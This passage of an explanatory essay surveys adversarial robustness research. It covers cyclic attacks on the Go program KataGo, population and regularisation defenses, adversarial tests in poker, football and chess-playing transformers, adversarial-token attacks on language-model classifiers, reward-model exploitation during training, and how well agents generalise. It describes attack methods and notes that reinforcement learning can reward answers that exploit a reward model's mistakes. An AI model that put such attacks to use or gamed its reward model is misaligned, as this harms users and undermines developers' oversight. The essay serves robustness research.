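Averaged over 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this method gained 77 Elo points over AlphaZero and 89 over Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit's early advantage had faded by the end of training. The method also raised an already strong 9×9 Go program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. The same amount of extra training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made almost no difference.

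This would probably help with mistakes that self-play exposes only occasionally. In the small tree, the few games in which White captures would have high regret, and the program would return to them. But if neither side ever finds the capture, Black's predicted win matches the result, so the regret stays close to zero. Tsai and colleagues describe their program as more robust, but like Trudeau and Bowling, they measured playing strength and did not train adversaries against their program.

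### Training against many opponents

Another approach is to train against a population of different opponents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives the usual argument that if every strategy loses to some other strategy, a player needs several to deal with different opponents. A perfect Go player wouldn't need this variety, so in Go the main benefit would come during training, when different opponents lead the program into different positions.

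Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general method for building such a population:

1. Every player in the population plays every other, and the program records the results.
2. It calculates the equilibrium mixture of the current players.
3. It trains a new player to beat that mixture.
4. It adds the new player to the population and repeats the process.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested versions of PSRO in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and in a similar game called differentiable Lotto. Both games are highly cyclic, and PSRO did far better than self-play. The best version trained each new player to exploit the opponents it could already beat and to ignore the others, which produced more varied players.

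AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related method called league training, in which players called exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the others. This comes close to building adversaries into training. Gleave and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, with new players continually joining a pool and training for a long time against a fixed opponent. In the small tree, a fixed opponent would give White time to learn both the strange move and the capture before Black changed.

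Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations kept cycling in their experiments, while populations above a certain size nearly always reached the best strategies. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate that size without working through the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested such a defense in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained victims against varied opponents in two simple environments, then trained new adversaries to beat those victims. The adversaries needed more training to succeed, and larger populations tended to give better protection. This is the right kind of test, but these environments have far less to explore than Go.

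In Go, this could take an enormous amount of compute. Of the cyclic attacks on the victim produced by the nine rounds of attack and defense, the one that needed the least compute took 211 GPU-days, even though it started from an already trained adversary. A hundred such attacks would take 21,100 GPU-days, about a third more than Wang and colleagues' minimum estimate for the entire training of the KataGo network they attacked. The hundred attacks might also resemble each other, as the nine iterated adversaries did when they all attacked loops.

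Choosing opponents and positions separately may miss some of the worst combinations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses them together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a separate collection of environments in which the program does badly. In a laser-tag game and a racing game, the hardest environment on average and the hardest opponent on average did not always make the hardest pair. The same is true in the small tree, where the position after the strange move is dangerous only against an opponent who captures.

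### Regularised learning

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest methods developed for games with hidden information. One of these, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better in each situation. Programs based on it have beaten professional poker players, but the method is difficult to use in very large games.

DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses regularisation to avoid cycling. Training penalises each player for moving too far from a reference strategy. This keeps both players from constantly switching to whatever beats the other's latest strategy, so they settle at a stable point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the method can run on very large games.

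It is less clear whether this would have prevented the cyclic attack. The problem in the small tree was that White stopped making the strange move, not that the players' strategies cycled. A penalty might help if the reference strategy made that move fairly often, because White would then keep trying it. But DeepNash also learns by playing itself, and a network that had never learned to recognise the capture could still miss it when playing both sides.

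Neither group tried PSRO, league training or regularised learning in Go. DeepNash and AlphaStar are best known for their results against strong human players, but KataGo had excellent results of that kind too. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning while an adversary tries to exploit it. The adversary could then no longer train against a fixed target, although the victim would need to learn the right lesson from each loss.

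### Adversarial tests in other games

Samvelyan's thesis, which appeared online in December 2025, also includes MADRID, a method for finding weaknesses without training a new opponent. MADRID searched a football video game for situations that a strong program called TiZero handled badly. It divided the pitch into 160 zones and grouped situations by the zone the ball was in. For each zone and each of several reference programs, it stored the most damaging situation found so far. It then repeatedly made small changes to a stored situation and measured how much better the reference program did from there than TiZero. If the gap was larger than for the stored situation, the new situation replaced it. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

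MADRID reveals a wide range of weaknesses, while a trained adversary usually settles on one. But it sets up each situation directly, as Lan and colleagues did by adding stones, so it doesn't show that an opponent could bring the situation about during a match. It also needs a reference program that handles the situation better than the program being tested. Other strong Go programs would have been little help in finding the cyclic attack, because they misjudged loops too.

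Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, instead let the attacker remove some of the victim's legal options. The victim played an enlarged version of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, in which it faced 5,531 different situations. It normally lost an average of 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when options disappeared at random, and 4.8 times as much, 3.00, when the attacker had learned which ones to remove. The attacker did best by targeting decisions that came up often and mattered a lot.

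One victim was a program trained by neural fictitious self-play, which approximates fictitious play with neural networks. In a smaller version of the poker game, its average loss grew from 0.13 to 1.89 per hand. The attack also worked in a chase game on a 5×5 grid where both players could see everything.

These losses don't measure exploitability in the sense used for KataGo. Taking away a player's options changes the game, and even a perfect player might do much worse in the new one. A Go opponent can't take away options, and the closest it can come is to reach a position where the rules forbid an important move, as the gift attack does with superko.

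## What does the Go result imply for other systems trained by reinforcement learning?

Tseng and colleagues tested their defenses on Go because they expected it to be one of the easier places to protect a program from exploitation. All three defenses failed, so the researchers concluded that protecting systems in open-ended, real-world settings would probably be even harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, draws the same conclusion.

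### The argument from Go

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Go favors the defender. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and being hard to exploit doesn't conflict with playing well.
2. KataGo had learned from tens of millions of games and played far above human level.
3. It still lost to very weak players, and none of the defenses stopped newly trained attackers.
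4. Systems in open settings have fewer of these advantages. They may have to deal with almost any text or image, and protecting them against tricks can make them worse at ordinary work.
5. Robustness will therefore probably be harder to achieve in those settings.

The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop, whereas in most other areas nobody can describe the next attack in advance. An expert can explain to a novice how the cyclic attack works and how to stop it, so Tseng and colleagues expected that a superhuman program could learn to stop it too.

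The conclusion assumes that Go is the easier case, and in some ways it isn't. KataGo has to move on every turn and can't ask for help. Its opponent can spend more than a hundred moves preparing a capture, and one lost group can decide the game. An agent that edits software can stop and ask a question, and a person can check its work or undo it. These safeguards can limit the damage from a network's blind spots, though they don't remove the blind spots themselves. The argument is therefore stronger for trained networks than for complete products with human and other checks.

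Tseng and colleagues also conclude, more modestly, that higher average performance and simple defenses may not be enough to make a system robust. They recommend measuring robustness separately as systems improve. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a system can be highly skilled without being robust, so this conclusion doesn't depend on Go being easier than all other tasks.

### What "superhuman" means

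Not everyone accepts that KataGo was superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it reliably. The post's original title said that Go had been "un-solved", and several readers objected because nobody has ever solved Go on a full-sized board, which would mean working out the result of perfect play. The author had meant only that programs were no longer better than all humans, and changed the title.

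It is harder to say whether a human champion could be beaten the same way. One commenter imagined a simulation of the chess player Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times to find a winning method. The author expected that only another top player could exploit any weakness in Carlsen's play. KataGo, by contrast, loses to an adversary that novices can beat. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because nobody can play a million games against a fixed copy of a human champion. A champion who lost twice to the same trick would also probably look for a defense before the third game.

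Another commenter suggested that KataGo is superhuman unless its opponent knows its weakness, a description that fits the evidence well. KataGo is far better than any human against ordinary opponents, but it doesn't beat every human who has prepared for it. The argument from Go requires only that KataGo be superhuman against ordinary opponents, because it is about whether great skill on ordinary inputs protects a system from unusual ones.

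The post's author had been certain that a strong Go program would properly learn liberties and living groups, which are basic ideas in a game with few concepts. KataGo seems to have learned something that nearly always gives the same answers as those concepts but differs on large loops. The author saw this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organized. Some readers agreed, while others thought KataGo had nearly learned the right concept and the adversary had exposed the remaining error.

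The hope was that KataGo's concepts had only one or two bugs, which training could fix, but each fix might instead leave room for another attack. Later experiments fit the second possibility better, although most of the new attacks still used loops of stones.

### Three claims about blind spots

Discussions of the Go result often merge three claims:

- **Blind spots exist.** There are situations that the system handles badly.
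- **A cheap search finds them.** Someone can discover a way to cause these failures for much less than it cost to train the system.
- **Normal use runs into them.** The failures happen often enough to matter even when nobody is looking for them.

The Go experiments are mainly evidence of how little compute it can take to find a blind spot. An attacker found one with a tenth of the victim's training compute, and an amateur could then exploit it by hand. Some critics consider the result unsurprising because any program that runs on a real computer must have some weakness in a game this large. That is true, but it doesn't imply that the weakness would be this easy to find or exploit.

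In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers to continue chess games written as lists of moves. A model that had fully learned the rules would choose a legal move after any legal sequence. On test games, the models with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

The attacker played White, using only legal moves, and tried to make the model reply with an illegal one. Let $s$ be the moves so far, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $M(b\mid sa)$ the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after White plays $a$. The strongest attack chose

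$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in W(s)}\;\max_{b\notin W(sa)}M(b\mid sa),$$

the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity compared this with White moves chosen at random and with moves chosen by the model itself. The table gives the share of games in which the model made an illegal move:

| How White's moves were chosen | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Same human-game model, after 60 random opening moves |
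|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By the model itself | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| By the attack | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

The model trained on human games seemed fairly hard to attack when games began with familiar openings. When they began with 30 random moves by each side instead, the attack succeeded more than twice as often. Balogh and Jelasity think the model looked more reliable than it was because its own moves kept the game close to its training data. Self-play may have hidden KataGo's weakness in a similar way.

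These models also made illegal moves when nobody was attacking them. A game requires many correct replies in a row, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time will still make a mistake in about 7% of games with 75 replies. The experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement learning or large models, since these transformers had only 86 million parameters and learned by predicting moves. But it shows that a model can score very high on ordinary games and still be vulnerable to an attack that nearly always works.

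### How much help does an attacker need?

The adversary that beat KataGo trained against a frozen copy of it, which no ordinary opponent does. Everyday problems for an agent, such as a confusing web page or a missing file, don't come from a search for its weaknesses. Developers can also make that kind of search harder by keeping a model's weights private, limiting how often people can query it, and updating it when somebody seems to be probing it.

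The attacker needs access to the target system only while searching for an attack. Kellin Pelrine later used the cyclic attack without a computer's help, and the original adversary won a few percent of its games against programs it had not faced in training. Anyone can download a model with public weights and attack a private copy for as long as they like.

The compute needed to find an attack also matters. The successful attacks on the defended Go programs used about 5% to 26% as much compute as training those programs had. Very few people could afford 5% of the cost of training a leading language model. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that fooling a language model can take far less. Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave worked on both that paper and the Go attacks.

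Howe and colleagues mainly attacked models that sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Their main attack used the model's weights to find ten tokens, or pieces of words, that would change the model's answer when added to the end of a text. Against spam classifiers from one family of models, the attack worked half the time, using for each text about a millionth of the compute that had gone into the model's initial training.

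Unlike ordinary obstacles, reinforcement learning searches for weaknesses. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Training reinforces whatever answers score highly, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can use new human judgments to correct the reward model as problems appear, much as researchers trained Go programs on new attacks. How well this works depends partly on how many corrections the reward model needs before new exploits become rare.

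### Do larger language models resist attack better?

Greater capability does not seem to bring robustness automatically, so the Go result may not be an exception. Howe and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and a second family with up to 14 billion. Before any training against attacks, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

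Training on attacked examples helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same level of protection.

Howe and colleagues then compared the cost of attack and defense. Let $D$ be the compute spent on defensive training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Their results roughly follow

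$$A=kD^{r},$$

with $r$ below 1 for every model size they tested. If $r$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the spending on defense would raise the attacker's cost by only about 41%. An attacker who also doubled their spending would come out ahead. But $k$ was higher for larger models, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually cost more than defending it. This is a more hopeful result than the Go experiments produced, though it relies on extending a trend well beyond the models tested.

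The defenses were also less reliable against new versions of an attack, as in Go. Larger models trained against adversarial tokens at the end of a text also resisted tokens placed 90% of the way through. Smaller models did worse, and no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A person would probably see all three placements as the same trick, just as strong Go players see the different cyclic attacks as one idea.

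Some similar evidence comes from reward models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million human or automated comparisons between answers. Inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger ones more often, while the middle-sized model was the most robust overall. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger reward model isn't always harder to fool.

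### Does normal use find the gaps?

KataGo was in public use for more than three years before anyone reported a reliable way to beat it. This is good evidence that ordinary games rarely exposed the weakness.

KataGo's record in ordinary play was weak evidence that its weakness was hard to exploit. People who played KataGo were mostly trying to play good Go, and had no reason to give up most of the board to set up a strange capture. Once the attack became public, online players soon found more kinds of loops of stones that KataGo misjudged. A good safety record for another system may likewise stop being informative when people have a new reason to look for failures.

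KataGo's average strength was unaffected too, and people could still use it to study their games. This isn't a reason to doubt the attack, because an average says very little about rare situations. Suppose a system succeeds in a share $a$ of ordinary tasks and a share $b$ of tasks with a rare obstacle, and that the obstacle appears in a share $q$ of all tasks. Its average success rate is

$$\bar s=(1-q)a+qb.$$

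Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of tasks without a particular obstacle and in none with it. If the obstacle occurs in 0.1% of tasks, the average success rate is 89.9%. Fixing the weakness completely would raise the average by less than 0.1 percentage points, which most tests would not detect. But an adversary can create the obstacle in nearly every task and reduce the success rate to almost zero.

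Whether a rare failure matters also depends on how widely people use the system. An error in one task out of 10,000 might never affect a particular user, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million tasks daily. We can't estimate from the Go evidence how common such errors are in other systems, because KataGo's normal games closely resemble its training games, while an agent may have to work in situations that its training never included.

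### Agents trained on simulated tasks

Developers train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on large collections of simulated tasks, such as using a website or repairing a program. More training gives the agent more practice with the situations in these tasks, but the tasks may still leave out rare obstacles.

If 1,000 kinds of obstacle each appeared in one simulated task out of a million, the chance that a particular kind never appeared in $N$ tasks would be about $e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}$. About 90% of the kinds would still be missing after 100,000 tasks, about 37% after a million, and probably none after ten million.

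More training can help an agent handle an obstacle only if the simulation can produce it. If every simulated tool either works or reports an error, the agent will never practice dealing with a tool that reports success but does nothing, however many tasks it completes. Go self-play, by contrast, could in principle produce any legal position. And meeting an obstacle once may not be enough, as KataGo's mistakes on new loops showed.

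Several recent studies have tested how well agents do outside their training environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, separately in each of five environments, including an online shop, a search task and a simulated household. On average, success rates in the training environment rose by 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but in the other environments they rose by only about three points for both.

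The worst result shows how a convenience in a simulation can leave a gap in what an agent learns. BabyAI, a simple grid world, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. After training there, the larger model's success rate in the online shop, which gives no such list, fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. More training in BabyAI would not have taught it to act without one, because BabyAI always provides it.

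*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses in an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on household tasks raised its success rate on those tasks from 21.9% to 82.5%, but lowered its success rate at online shopping from 38.3% to 30.5% and in a simulated science laboratory from 18% to 10%. The researchers trained a separate copy of the starting model in each of four environments, and every copy got worse in all three of the others.

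Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the color of a wall, also reduced the losses and took few extra resources. Before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded in an average of 18% of tasks in the three environments other than the shop. Training in the shop reduced this to 13.3%, but with irrelevant details in about half of the training attempts it was 17.7%. This prevented almost all of the loss but didn't give the agent new skills in those environments.

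*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. Within 100 training steps, the model's score on this task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its predictions also improved in three areas where it had received no such training:

| Area | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
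| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

This model predicts what an environment will do but doesn't choose actions in it, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for agents. They do show that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can teach something general. Xi and colleagues also found some generalization when training on the search task raised their larger model's success in the online shop by 18.5 points, probably because both tasks reward good searches.

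The Go attackers were looking for weaknesses, but these studies show that ordinary changes in the environment can cause failures too. However, the agents were small, and most trained in a single environment. Xi and colleagues also trained a model on all five of their environments together, and it did well across them. Leading companies can train on far more varied tasks, which should leave fewer of the common gaps.

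### Can an agent reason its way out?

The best reason to doubt that the Go result applies to language-model agents is that KataGo lacks their general knowledge. It learned only from Go games, and its network doesn't change during play. A language-model agent has already learned from a huge amount of text, including descriptions of many problems missing from its simulated tasks. It can also read an error message, look up a solution, or try a different approach.

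Recent models seem to be good at adapting to unfamiliar situations. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. KataGo has no comparable ability to work out a new game from a few attempts.

Progress on real work has also been fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents a varied set of paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such a large rise on varied projects would be hard to explain if agents could handle only the exact situations in their training tasks.

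However, the index measures average success, and nobody chose its projects to expose an agent's worst mistakes. By the formula above, an agent could score very well and still fail almost every time it met a particular rare obstacle. Similarly, KataGo misjudged loops for years while its rating rose.

Reasoning helps most when the agent detects that something is wrong. KataGo often predicted an almost certain win until just before the capture. Xi and colleagues found similar overconfidence in their agents. In every setting they examined, more than 10% of the failures involved agents that held to a mistaken assumption without checking it. In one example, an agent trained on household tasks kept repeating almost the same search with the same results.

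Explicit reasoning seems to help agents in new environments. Liu and colleagues found that letting a model think step by step during training preserved more of its ability in other environments, even when it didn't improve performance in the training environment. For a closer comparison with the Go experiments, researchers could train an adversary against a leading agent that can reason, use tools and remember earlier attempts. The analogy with KataGo would be much weaker if the agent learned to stop each new attack after a few losses. If small changes to the attack kept working, general knowledge would not have solved the problem that KataGo had with loops.
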